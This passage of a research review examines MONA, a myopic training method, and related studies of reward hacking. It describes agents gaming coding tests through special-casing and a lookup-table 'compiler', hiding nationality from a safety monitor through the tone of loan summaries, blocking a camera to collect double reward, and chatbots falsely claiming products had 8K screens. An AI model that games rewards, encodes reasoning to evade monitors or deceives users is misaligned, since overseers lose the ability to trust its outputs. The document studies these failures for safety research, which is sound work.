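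The prompts also told the model to output code without any reasoning. The ordinary RL agent therefore could not write out a plan for the hack before choosing its tests, so training had to build the coordination between the two steps gradually. Current agents often reason at length before they act. An agent that already knew that easy tests make the code easier to write could think of the hack during its first step. MONA would then only withhold the reward for carrying it out.

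All ten runs of each method used the same model and the same two-step task, so their agreement does not show that the result would hold for other models or longer tasks. The experiment would also be difficult to repeat exactly, because Google DeepMind did not share some proprietary details of the RL procedure. Heath's reproduction covers only the gridworld.

### Code that recognizes the tests

Farquhar and colleagues found that their agent sometimes used a single-step hack called special-casing instead. It wrote a long series of "if" statements that recognized each test's input and returned the expected output.

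The length penalty made special-casing different tests less rewarding than solving the problem. In the sorting problem, a line that recognizes one short list and returns the sorted version takes roughly 35 characters. Ten such lines would incur a penalty of about 0.7, compared with about 0.03 for `return sorted(A)`, and both programs would pass ten correct tests. But if all ten tests are the same, the program can just return a constant. Ordinary RL eventually reached this strategy, which is a multi-step hack because repeating the test in the first step lets the special-cased program stay short in the second.

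The penalty only helps when honest code is shorter than the list of cases. Some typical answers in the experiment were around 500 characters long, which incurs a penalty of 1.0, so a list of ten short cases could have received a smaller penalty. On larger projects, honest code can be much longer than a list of cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 substantial tasks with visible tests, then checked the results with hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in this table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

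Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run ranked the table above the compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. A penalty on lines of code would have favored the table even more. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare, and that agents more often built features that worked separately but failed in combination. Their study involved no RL training, so it shows what happens when a program selects code by its visible score, not what an agent learns from being rewarded for that score.

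Special-casing fits Farquhar and colleagues' assumption that single-step hacks are easier to detect, because the evidence is in the code. The auditing procedure in *TestJack* (2026) compares the fixed values in a program with those in its tests, then changes a suspicious input slightly to see how the program responds. The first check would miss `return A`, which contains no copied values. The second would expose it when someone tried an unsorted list, but only to a person or program that had the right answer to compare against.

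## The loan-decision experiment with a language model

In the programming experiment, the overseer never checked how much the tests covered. In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, Loan Applications, the overseer looks for the right problem but fails to see it. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, decides whether to approve loans. It is meant to ignore the applicant's nationality, but in the invented data nationality predicts the rewarded answer perfectly. The task represents steganography, in which agents hide part of their reasoning in innocent-looking text.

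### The task and its data

Each episode has two steps. The model first reads an application and writes a summary of the factors that matter for the decision. It then sees only this summary and answers "accept" or "reject". The prompts don't mention nationality. As in the programming task, the model has no private space for reasoning.

A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitors the summaries, rating each from 0 to 10 for how much it discusses or alludes to nationality. A summary that never refers to nationality gets 0, one that lets a reader easily infer it gets 5, and one that discusses it explicitly gets at least 7. The training program multiplies the rating by −0.1, so the penalty can reach −1. The decision earns 1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

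A program generates the applications. Every applicant wants to borrow $5,000, and the program picks age, income, gender, education and occupation at random. It sets expenses by adding random noise to income, so about half the applicants spend more than they earn. The labels then take three steps:

1. The program labels an application "accept" if income exceeds expenses and "reject" otherwise.
2. It reverses a randomly chosen 30% of the labels.
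3. It makes the applicant Welsh if the final label is "accept" and English if it is "reject".

An applicant's cash flow, meaning whether income exceeds expenses, therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. The other attributes do not help, because they have no connection to the labels. The best an agent can do without nationality is to follow cash flow, which earns on average

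0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that accepted everyone would average about 0, and one that decided by nationality would average 1. Any sustained score well above 0.4 on new applications must come from using nationality. This makes the experiment unusually easy to interpret, since overseers of real tasks rarely know the highest score an agent can get honestly.

### What each method rewards

Both methods use the same penalty and the same decision reward. Ordinary RL trains the summary on the sum of the two, while MONA trains it on the penalty alone. The table shows the consequences for four kinds of summary, assuming no discount and a decision that makes the best use of the summary's contents.

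| How the summary treats nationality | Penalty | Average decision reward | Total that trains the summary in ordinary RL | Total that trains the summary in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Discusses it explicitly (rating 7) | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Makes it easy to infer (rating 5) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Conveys it without the monitor noticing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

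Under ordinary RL, the penalty is just large enough to make discussing nationality explicitly worse than not mentioning it. It is too small to discourage a strong hint, and a hint that the monitor misses avoids the penalty and earns the highest reward. Under MONA, a summary that conveys nationality unnoticed earns the same reward as one that leaves it out. The agent therefore has no reason to learn to convey nationality covertly, but training would not remove the habit if the agent already had it. Both methods train the decision on the biased labels, so a MONA agent would also learn to use any information about nationality that reached it.

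### Scores and penalties

Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method. The MONA agents reached roughly the 0.4 ceiling, and the ordinary RL agents scored well above it. The team's blog post describes the ordinary RL score as near-perfect.

The monitor found almost nothing wrong with either group. The average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.002 would result if one summary in a hundred were rated 2 and the rest 0. A developer who relied on the score and the monitor would have chosen the ordinary RL agents, since they scored higher and the monitor found just as little wrong with them.

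The monitor's instructions cover indirect allusions to nationality as well as open statements of it, and Farquhar and colleagues consider the monitor close to what a reasonable developer would use. Under ordinary RL, the agent still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. As far as the researchers know, this was the first demonstration that standard RL training can lead a language-model agent to use steganography. Earlier studies had generally suggested a hidden code to the model or used less common multi-agent training setups.

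### Changing only the nationality

A score above 0.4 is strong evidence that an agent uses nationality, but an agent that saw the same applications repeatedly might also reach it by memorizing some of the randomly reversed labels. To find out what caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues took applications from the training data and changed only the stated nationality, keeping the correct label the same. The agent then wrote a new summary and made a new decision.

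If an agent decides purely by nationality, this change turns every right answer into a wrong one, and its average score falls from 1 to −1. An agent that follows cash flow still scores 0.4, because income and expenses are unchanged. An agent that had memorized applicants by their other details would also keep its score.

The ordinary RL agents' scores fell steeply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The ordinary RL agents' decisions therefore depended on nationality. Because the model decides without seeing the application, the information about nationality can only have come from the summary, which the monitor had passed.

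Comparing acceptance rates would have been less informative. In this data, 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English applicants have a positive cash flow, so a fair agent that looked only at cash flow would accept them at those rates and might appear biased. Changing one attribute and holding the rest fixed distinguishes bias from fair use of cash flow.

The test requires someone to know which attribute to change. The experiment's designers knew because they had planted the bias. A bank worried about nationality bias could run the same test on its own system, but it could not test for a bias nobody had thought of. The experiment uses an easily tested attribute to stand in for such unknown biases, and MONA's training did not rely on the test.

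### Does the hack need two coordinated steps?

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, so it matters whether the hack in this experiment was one. An agent might succeed just by writing slanted summaries that would sway any reader. Or it might learn both to write summaries and to read them in a matching way, in which case the hack depends on training in both steps.

In an appendix added to the paper in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They give the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has had none of the loan training, and let it make the decisions. They then calculate

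(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

and call the result the learned decision advantage. It is 0 if the untrained reader does just as well as the agent, and it grows as success comes to depend on the agent making its own decisions.

The MONA agent's advantage over the frozen model was about 50%. If the agent scores 0.4, the frozen model scores 0.2, which means the agent makes 70% of decisions correctly and the frozen model 60%. The advantage came from a skill the frozen model lacked, not from hacking. The MONA agents wrote neutral summaries and learned in the second step how to decide well from them.

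Under ordinary RL, the advantage started low and gradually rose to a similar value. Farquhar and colleagues think the agent first learned to write summaries that exploited how an untrained model makes decisions, then became better at decoding its own summaries as they became less useful to the frozen model. The rise is good evidence that the final hack was coordinated. The final value alone would not show this, because honest MONA agents reached about the same value. The nationality test is needed to distinguish them from the agents that hacked.

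The early phase is less clearly a multi-step hack, because only the summary had to change. MONA still would not have reinforced slanted summaries, because the reward for them arrives only after the decision. A later experiment shows that this protection disappears if the approval is based on a frozen model's decisions.

Evidence for the coordinated phase comes only from the original study. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, recreated the task with a smaller model and extra rewards for the hack, and found only the early phase. The trained model and an untrained one each made about 88% of decisions correctly from the summaries. They attribute the difference in results to the model's ability and the stability of its training, and see no conflict with the original study.

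### The accidental sign flip

While revising the paper, Farquhar and colleagues found that a coding mistake in one experiment had swapped the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent had earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost indistinguishable from those with the penalty, which gave them reason to doubt that the penalty is what taught the agent to hide information.

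With the sign reversed, hiding nationality made no sense as a way to earn reward. A summary that openly based its guidance on nationality could have earned 1 from the monitor and led to a decision worth another 1. Training still produced summaries that hid their use of nationality, which earned about 1 in total, half the available reward.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training, which Gemini had received before the experiment, is responsible. Such training discourages a model from openly displaying bias, such as by basing a loan decision on nationality. RL can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. If the agent almost never mentions nationality, a reward for mentioning it has little effect, and a less direct way of passing on the information is easier to learn. The penalty curve fits this account, since the monitor hardly ever reacted at any point in training.

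Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Models Say What They Learn?*, found something similar without a monitor. They trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a version of the task in which it writes its reasoning and its recommendation in a single answer. The data favoured Canadian applicants over American ones. After training, recommendations followed nationality in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but the model never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" still appeared in 43.9% of its answers, compared with 42.8% before training, usually where it restated the applicant's details.

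Safety training may be only part of the explanation. The researchers also rewarded decisions based on attributes that a lender could reasonably consider, such as education, and the model still cited most of them fairly rarely. When a reward depends only on the decision, a model gains nothing by starting to explain the real basis for it. That doesn't explain the run with the reversed sign, where Gemini would have gained by mentioning nationality, so some prior reluctance seems likely there. Repeating that run with a model that had received no safety training would directly test whether the training caused this reluctance.

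The paper warns developers not to combine a monitor's score with ordinary RL unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. That warning is still sensible, but given these results, leaving the monitor out of training would probably not have kept the summaries honest, because the decision reward was enough to produce the hack in a model that already avoided stating the bias openly.

MONA would not have helped in the single-answer version, where the hack takes only one step.

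### What the approval contributed

In this task, the monitor's penalty serves as MONA's approval of the summary. The penalty was close to zero for nearly every summary, so it barely distinguished better summaries from worse ones, and reversing its sign made hardly any difference. The safety benefit must therefore have come from the myopic training, which kept the reward for the decision from affecting how the agent learned to write summaries. Myopic training without approval would probably have produced much the same agent.

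MONA succeeded because Gemini could already write adequate summaries and only had to learn how to decide from them, so the experiment leaves the approval-directed part of the proposal largely untested. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as evidence that approval need not be perfect, since the monitor judges one narrow criterion and ignores everything else that makes a summary useful. But the approval barely varied, so the experiment cannot show how well an agent learns from imperfect guidance.

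The penalty might have mattered more if the starting model had routinely stated each applicant's nationality in its summaries. Myopic training without a penalty would not have discouraged these statements, and the model would have learned to use the information in its decisions. Under MONA, the penalty would have taught the model to leave the explicit statements out.

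## The gridworld experiments on planning horizon and noisy approval

Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment tests how MONA depends on the length of a plan and the quality of the approval. Neither language-model experiment could show this, because their episodes had only two steps, with no intermediate horizon between one-step training and ordinary RL, and the approval in the loan task hardly varied. The third experiment uses a much simpler gridworld, Camera Dropbox, where an episode can last 50 steps. The gridworld is small enough for a computer to work out the best move in every position, so the team could set the optimization horizon to any length and give the overseer errors of any size.

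### The board, the hole and the camera

The board is a 4 × 4 grid with a hole in the bottom left corner. It holds an agent and two boxes, which the agent pushes by walking into them. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along that row towards the hole. The designers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole, and the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. Both boxes start in the four central squares, and the quickest solution from there takes four moves.

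The observed reward is 1 for every box that goes into the hole. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it. Both subtract 0.01 per step. To earn the observed reward twice, the agent can leave one box in the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view, and push the other into the hole from above. It then pushes the blocking box in too.

The table compares the returns, using invented step counts.

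| What the agent does | Steps | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes one box in | 5 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes both in | 15 | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | 1 − 1 − 0.15 = −0.15 |
| Never gets a box in | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Without discounting, a second box is worth the detour unless it takes at least 100 extra steps, and no episode is that long. An agent that maximizes observed return will therefore hack from any position where it has time to finish.

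The task is adapted from Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), which aimed to show, without loaded words such as "autonomy" or "consciousness", how people could lose control of a machine. Armstrong's robot has six blocks and gets a reward if the hole contains a block, but each block has only a 99% chance of counting. A second block raises the chance of a reward from 0.99 to 0.9999. If the penalty for each step is small enough, this gain makes blocking the camera worthwhile. The incentive in Camera Dropbox is far larger, because the second box doubles the reward.

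Armstrong also pointed out that a robot could learn the trick by trial and error, without any model of the camera. A demonstration on the writer Gwern's website, *DQN agent in toy control problem*, tried this with a neural network on a 5 × 7 board. Within 3,000 actions, the network seemed to learn to push a block into the hole. By 30,000, it seemed to have learned to push a block into the camera's row first, though its behaviour was hard to interpret.

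### An overseer that already knows the answer

To build the approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed an optimal policy for the intended reward. This policy pushes in one box by the shortest route. They used its value function, which gives the intended return the policy would still collect from each position, as the approval. To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ε, testing values of ε from 0 to 0.9.

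Without a discount, a position that is n moves from finishing has a value of 1 − 0.01n. Suppose the agent has just pushed a box into the bottom row and needs four more moves to get it into the hole. The first of those moves leaves three, so its approval is 0.97. If the agent instead steps towards the other box, it would then need five moves to return and finish, so the approval is 0.95. Both moves carry the same 0.01 penalty, so an agent trained with MONA prefers the first by 0.02. The reward for a second box is too far away to affect the comparison.

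Noise easily hides a difference of 0.02. If the errors on the two moves are independent, the better move gets the higher approval only about 52% of the time with noise of 0.3. Larger losses are harder to hide. A push that leaves both boxes permanently stuck with 45 steps to go lowers the value from about 0.95 to −0.45. Noise of 0.3 would almost never hide this loss, and noise of 0.9 would hide it about one time in seven. Moderate noise therefore makes approval a poor guide to which way to walk, but it rarely hides a serious mistake.

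Adding noise to the approval tests how accurate it must be, but the overseer is unrealistically well informed. The team could compute the approval only because they had written down the intended reward and solved the task with it. Any developer able to do that could train on the intended reward directly and would not need MONA. A commenter on Armstrong's original post made much the same objection, asking why anyone would reward every block when a penalty for extra blocks was so easy to write. Another replied that the simplicity makes the problem easy to see but also easy to dismiss. For MONA, the simplicity is reasonable because it allows a controlled test of the training method, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether a real overseer could supply this kind of approval.

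Random noise is also less harmful than many human errors in one respect, because it is not systematically related to the hack. A human overseer might consistently fail to see why a box in front of the camera matters, and would then misjudge every such position in the same direction. Heath lists correlated and adversarial errors among the conditions that still need testing.

### What happens as the horizon grows

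For each noise level, Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimization horizon from 1 step (MONA) to 50 steps (ordinary RL) by changing the number of value iteration updates. They then ran each agent from different starting positions and recorded how often it failed, pushed in one box, or pushed in both.

With perfect approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box and did not hack. As the horizon grew, the agent hacked by blocking the camera in a larger share of starting positions. The approval was the same at every horizon, so this is the paper's clearest evidence that accurate step-by-step approval is not enough to prevent hacking when training also counts distant rewards.

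Noise mainly affected the short horizons. As the approval became less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to get any box into the hole reliably. This is probably because the actual reward of 1, once it falls within the horizon, is much easier to distinguish from the errors than differences of 0.02 are. Even with large noise, the agent performed well and never hacked at some horizons, but hacking appeared again at longer ones.

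The best planning horizon therefore depends on how good the overseer's approval is. If the approval is perfect, a longer horizon adds risk and no benefit. If it is poor, a somewhat longer horizon makes the agent competent, but the designers have to keep it too short to allow the hack.

The observed return can't show a developer when to stop lengthening the horizon, because it keeps rising when hacking begins. In the example with invented step counts, it rises from 0.95 to 1.85 as the agent switches from the intended behaviour to the hack. A developer who tuned the horizon for the highest score would therefore choose one beyond the safe range. Farquhar and colleagues could identify that range only because they also had the intended reward.

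The follow-up post *MONA three month later* compares the short end of this scale with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of single responses. On this view, a developer can start close to existing practice and let the model plan further ahead for real rewards, as far as seems safe. The gridworld results support this only loosely. *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* says the trade-off between safety and performance holds "to some extent".

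### Training without approval

Farquhar and colleagues also repeated the sweep with the approval set to zero everywhere. The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, because no box can reach the hole in fewer than four moves from the start. With a horizon of three or less, the agent's first decision therefore accounts only for step costs.

Armstrong's own program, which he describes in *Toy model of the AI control problem*, shows the same progression in a world without any approval. It also fills in a table of values, and the number of updates sets how far ahead the robot plans:

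| Planning depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, which stops the step costs |
| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the camera turns it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in every box by the most efficient route |

At planning depths between 6 and 17, the robot can do the job but does not yet block the camera. It stops at one box without being told to, because the hack takes more steps than the intended solution and a planner of medium depth finds only the shorter one.

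Surprisingly, the agent with no approval in the MONA sweep avoided hacking better than the agent with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). One plausible explanation is that a large random error can make a step towards the hack look attractive, and a few such steps can bring the second reward within the horizon. Without approval, the agent has no incentive to take those steps unless its horizon is already long enough to include the second reward.

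Farquhar and colleagues conclude that myopia provides the safety and approval provides the competence. The comparison broadly supports this, and it fits the loan experiment, where the agents avoided the hack even though approval was nearly constant. But approval also affects safety, since making it noisier increased hacking. An overseer whose judgement is close to random should perhaps leave some steps unrated, at least where the agent can already manage them.

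### Training a neural network

Value iteration stores a separate number for every position, so it has no shared weights that can link late rewards to early moves, as a neural network does. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on Camera Dropbox with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They ran ten trials with ordinary RL and ten with MONA with perfect approval.

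The paper presents the outcome as training curves. Heath extracted the final rates from the data that the team released:

| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Excluding step costs, these rates give ordinary RL an average observed return of about 1.91 and an intended return of about 0.08. MONA gets about 1.00 on both. The agents with the lower intended return again get the higher training reward, here by a wide margin.

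Heath's figures confirm what the original runs produced, but they are not a replication of them. He reran the value-iteration program on his own computer, while the original PPO runs took about a million steps each and he did not repeat them at that length. (His own shorter PPO runs mainly test approval learned from data, which is a separate question.)

Sharing weights between positions did not bring the hack back in this small world. But perfect approval made the test easier, because it corrected every early move that strayed from the shortest honest route. The sweeps over noise and horizon used value iteration, and the paper does not report how a neural network behaves when its approval is unreliable, which is the combination closest to a real system.

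### Starting from an agent that already hacks

An agent might avoid a hack because training gives it no incentive to hack, or because it never tries the hack and so never learns that it would get more reward. Safety that depended on the second reason would be fragile, because a more capable agent, or one that had learned the hack elsewhere, could start hacking under the same training. The approval in Camera Dropbox does steer exploration, since it leads the agent along the intended route before it has much chance to discover anything else.

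To separate the two explanations, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that hacked every time, so the agent was certain to encounter the hack and collect both rewards. They then trained it with MONA. The agent still gave up the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task.

Under MONA, the second box still earns 1, but none of this reward reaches the earlier moves that kept the camera blocked. The agent chooses between moves at those steps by approval alone, which is slightly higher for finishing the job honestly. Once the agent stops making the detour, it no longer reaches the position where the second box is available.

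The team ran this test three times and plotted the trial with the highest observed reward, noting that all three looked much the same. This choice is harmless here, although picking the best of three would normally be suspect. A run that kept hacking would have had a higher observed reward, so it would have been the one plotted.

*MONA three month later* draws the broad conclusion from the run that MONA can prevent multi-step reward hacking however inclined the initial model is to do it. The run is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack. It is less certain that a large language model would drop an established habit as readily, because unlearning here depended on each step of the detour getting lower approval, if only by a few hundredths. In the loan task, approval did not differ between honest summaries and hints that the monitor missed.

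### Larger boards and harder hacks

Two further variations show what determines the safe range of horizons. In one, Farquhar and colleagues made the board larger. The intended behaviour and the hack both took more steps, so each required a longer horizon, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

In the other, they made only the hack harder. They replaced the two solid boxes with four partly transparent ones, and varied the number needed to block the camera from one to three. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. With four boxes, the agent could also push in more than two, which they counted separately as a more severe hack.

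In a hypothetical example, the honest route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15, so a horizon of 5 to 14 steps is long enough for the honest route but too short for the hack. A board that doubles both lengths shifts this range to 10 to 29 steps. If blocking the camera instead takes so much more work that the hack needs 30 steps while the honest route still takes 5, the range widens to 5 to 29 steps.

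The true upper limit on the horizon is lower than this arithmetic suggests, because an agent can begin a hack by accident. The shortest route that doesn't involve hacking may require pushing a box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera. From there, a horizon that was too short at the start may be long enough to plan the rest of the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also interpret the result in terms of step size. Letting the agent do more in each step, with the horizon fixed at one, is much like lengthening the horizon. The harder a hack is to carry out, the larger the steps can safely be. They add that in practice nobody will know how hard the hack is, so designers will have to make a conservative estimate.

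That estimate could be very hard to make. In Camera Dropbox, the hack is always longer than the honest solution, because the agent has to push in one box before it can push in two. But in many real tasks, faking a result takes less work than producing it. If the honest route took 20 steps and the hack took 8, a horizon long enough to find the honest route from rewards alone would also be long enough to find the hack. The designers would have to keep the horizon below 8 steps and rely on the overseer's approval to guide the agent through the rest.

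## Experiments that change where approval comes from

In all three tasks, MONA's agents avoided multi-step hacks, and the approval for an action did not depend on what happened later in the agent's own episode. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this independence is essential. To test this, they deliberately made approval depend on later events in the loan task while keeping the training myopic.

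### What the overseer may look at

The rule forbids approval based on what an action led to, but overseers can still write a scoring formula, collect human ratings, train a model to predict those ratings, or have an AI system check each step against written principles. Because the agent needs approval only during training, overseers can spend far longer on a rating than a live decision would allow. The agent may also argue for its action before the overseer rates it, but this makes single-step hacking more likely because a misleading argument can win approval.

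Overseers can probably see the state that immediately follows an action without harm, but problems arise when approval depends on later states. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked how MONA would train an agent that uses a computer. Someone replied that the overseer should see the state immediately after each action, which would help it notice slips such as opening a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table. This fits Theorem 3.1, under which a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state that follows its action.

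### A frozen model makes the decision

In the main version of the loan task, a monitor rates each summary for references to nationality. For this experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead had a frozen model read the agent's summary and decide whether to accept the applicant. They used the reward for that decision as the approval of the summary.

This seems a sensible way to judge a summary, and it prevents one kind of hack. Under ordinary RL, the same network learns both to write the summaries and to read them, so the agent can develop a private code, which a frozen reader cannot learn. Using real results also keeps the approval from becoming overly optimistic. A contributor to the MONA project had earlier proposed a similar scheme for reasoning models in a comment on the team's blog post. He thought that its grounding in real outcomes might be an advantage over MONA, and that manipulation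 of the frozen model might be a weakness.

The agent quickly learned to manipulate the frozen model's decisions by expressing the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. By changing only the nationality on the applications, the researchers showed that the decisions depended on it.

Summaries from the agent trained with ordinary RL show how subtle such a slant can be. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" in her favor. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and left the figures alone, it cited an "extremely low margin" as a risk. Neither summary mentions a country, but even a reader with no training in the task would be more inclined to lend after reading the first. The prompt for the decision step tells the reader to make its own decision regardless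 of the summary's opinion, but this instruction was evidently not enough to protect against the slant.

The agent learned this because slanting the summary earned more approval. Going by the earlier test with a frozen reader, a neutral summary would earn an average approval of about 0.2, while a slanted summary that sways the frozen model every time earns 1. Training still optimizes only the summary's own score, as MONA requires, but that score now depends on the later decision. Under the original monitor, both summaries would have earned 0. Freezing the reader removed the agent's reason to coordinate with its future self, but the agent still had a reason to influence whichever model finished the task.

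Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step hack, although only the summary has to change, as in the early phase of ordinary RL. The comparison is informative either way, because training was equally myopic with both sources of approval and the agent learned to use nationality only when the approval came from outcomes.

The experiment covers a single task, and the tone might not have influenced a more careful reader than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Still, the result suggests a risk in automatic step scores such as Math-Shepherd's, which depend on how well a model finishes a partial solution. Training on these scores rewards an agent for writing whatever leads that model to a high-scoring answer.

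### Six ways of building approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The earlier invented example helps to compare them. After action A, the agent can earn 1.0 on the next step by using a trick unknown to the overseer, or 0.4 without it. After action B, it can earn 0.7 through honest work. Suppose also that the overseer is less skilled than the agent, and would earn 0.3 after A and 0.5 after B. Both actions have the same immediate reward, so the agent chooses the one with the higher approval.

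| How the approval arises | Approval of A | Approval of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they would finish the task themselves | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| The overseer predicts how well the agent will finish it | 0.4 | 0.7 | B |
| A stronger predictor, which has noticed the trick, forecasts the agent's reward | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and stumbles on the trick half the time | 0.65 | 0.5 | A |
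| The agent finishes the task in a simulator that includes the trick | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |

An overseer who rates an action by predicting how well they would do if they took over afterward gives credit only to actions they could make use of. This is very safe but restrictive. A chess player rating moves this way would mark down a move that led to a position only a stronger player could win.

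Predicting the agent's result relaxes this restriction, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised or carried out. The overseer still approves an action only if they can see why it helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be the right choice in many cases, and say they used it in their main experiments.

Delegating the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, lets the agent use more strategies, but the overseer has to trust the predictor. In the loan task, traders in a market might notice that a summary hints at nationality, expect it to earn a high reward and bid up its approval. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing about it. This happens more reliably when the traders are better at forecasting the observed reward.

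If the overseer instead finishes the task in a simulator, approval rewards only hacks that the overseer might carry out, perhaps without realizing it. In the example, the agent prefers A when the overseer happens to use the trick more than about 29% of the time. An agent can raise that chance by nudging the overseer towards the trick, as the agent did with the frozen model in the loan experiment.

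When the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, its incentives are almost the same as in ordinary RL. The only protection left is that the agent gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues remark that a developer might as well run ordinary RL in the simulator. If approval instead copies the real outcome, the method is ordinary RL.

The order is a reasoned conjecture, and the researchers leave it to others to test the full range in a realistic setting. Prediction markets are an example of the uncertainty in the middle of the list. The January 2025 blog post by Farquhar and colleagues listed running a market as one possible basis for approval. A reader objected that traders might correctly guess that a plan would produce a "good outcome" without understanding how. A reply pointed out that the paper discussed this problem, and agreed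 that individual humans would then no longer understand the strategy.

In a stricter follow-up post three months later, the team ruled out using a highly accurate simulator, "like a prediction market", to see the future and then rating whether the result looked good. This would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks. The paper had already raised the underlying concern, so mostly the emphasis had changed, but anyone who had read only the first post would have got the wrong advice.

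Basing approval on outcomes is harmful only if something scores the outcomes wrongly. The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox was about as close to a simulated outcome as approval can get, and it was safe because the researchers calculated it from the intended reward. Likewise, if the labels in the loan data had followed cash flow alone, an agent that steered the frozen model towards high-scoring decisions would have steered it towards fair ones. The rule against basing approval on outcomes is for cases where nobody can be sure that a good-looking result is good.

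### Showing evaluators the outcome

Ratings based on outcomes are sometimes more trustworthy than ratings based on forecasts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. Customers who rate the advice as soon as the conversation ends are rating their expectations, which the chatbot can raise by lying. To remedy this, the researchers used hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

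In the main task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or none, and under ordinary feedback rates the service immediately. Under hindsight simulation, a language model first works out whether the purchase met the requirement, and the customer learns this before giving a rating. The same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, also played the customers in training, which used 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations.

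Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers the score.

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot with near-perfect ratings and an average true utility of −0.71. In one example, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Trained with hindsight simulation, the same starting model reached a true utility of +0.18 and told the customer that no option met the requirement. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, true utility was still +0.12.

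They then tried a pair of trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they saw the outcome, so these early ratings were of little use as a training signal. Training with hindsight had only a small effect on sycophancy in the narrower sense of shifting answers with the user's stated preferences. On a benchmark that measures this, the score was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Training with hindsight mainly stopped the chatbot from making false claims about products.

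Hindsight simulation is structured much like the frozen-model experiment. In both, the agent in training writes a text, a reader that is not learning makes a decision based on it, and the result helps determine the agent's reward. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so the chatbot can't influence whether the simulated television has an 8K screen, but it can still influence which television the customer buys. Steering the customer is good here because the result is scored correctly. A customer who ends up with a suitable, cheap television has been well advised. In the loan task, by contrast, the biased labels rewarded the agent for steering the reader towards discrimination.

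This explains why the two groups give opposite advice. Liang and colleagues address a single-step hack in which the agent misleads the evaluator's forecast and the outcome reveals the deception. MONA addresses hacks in which the agent can use several steps to make the outcome look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that, for future superhuman systems, it is safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight.

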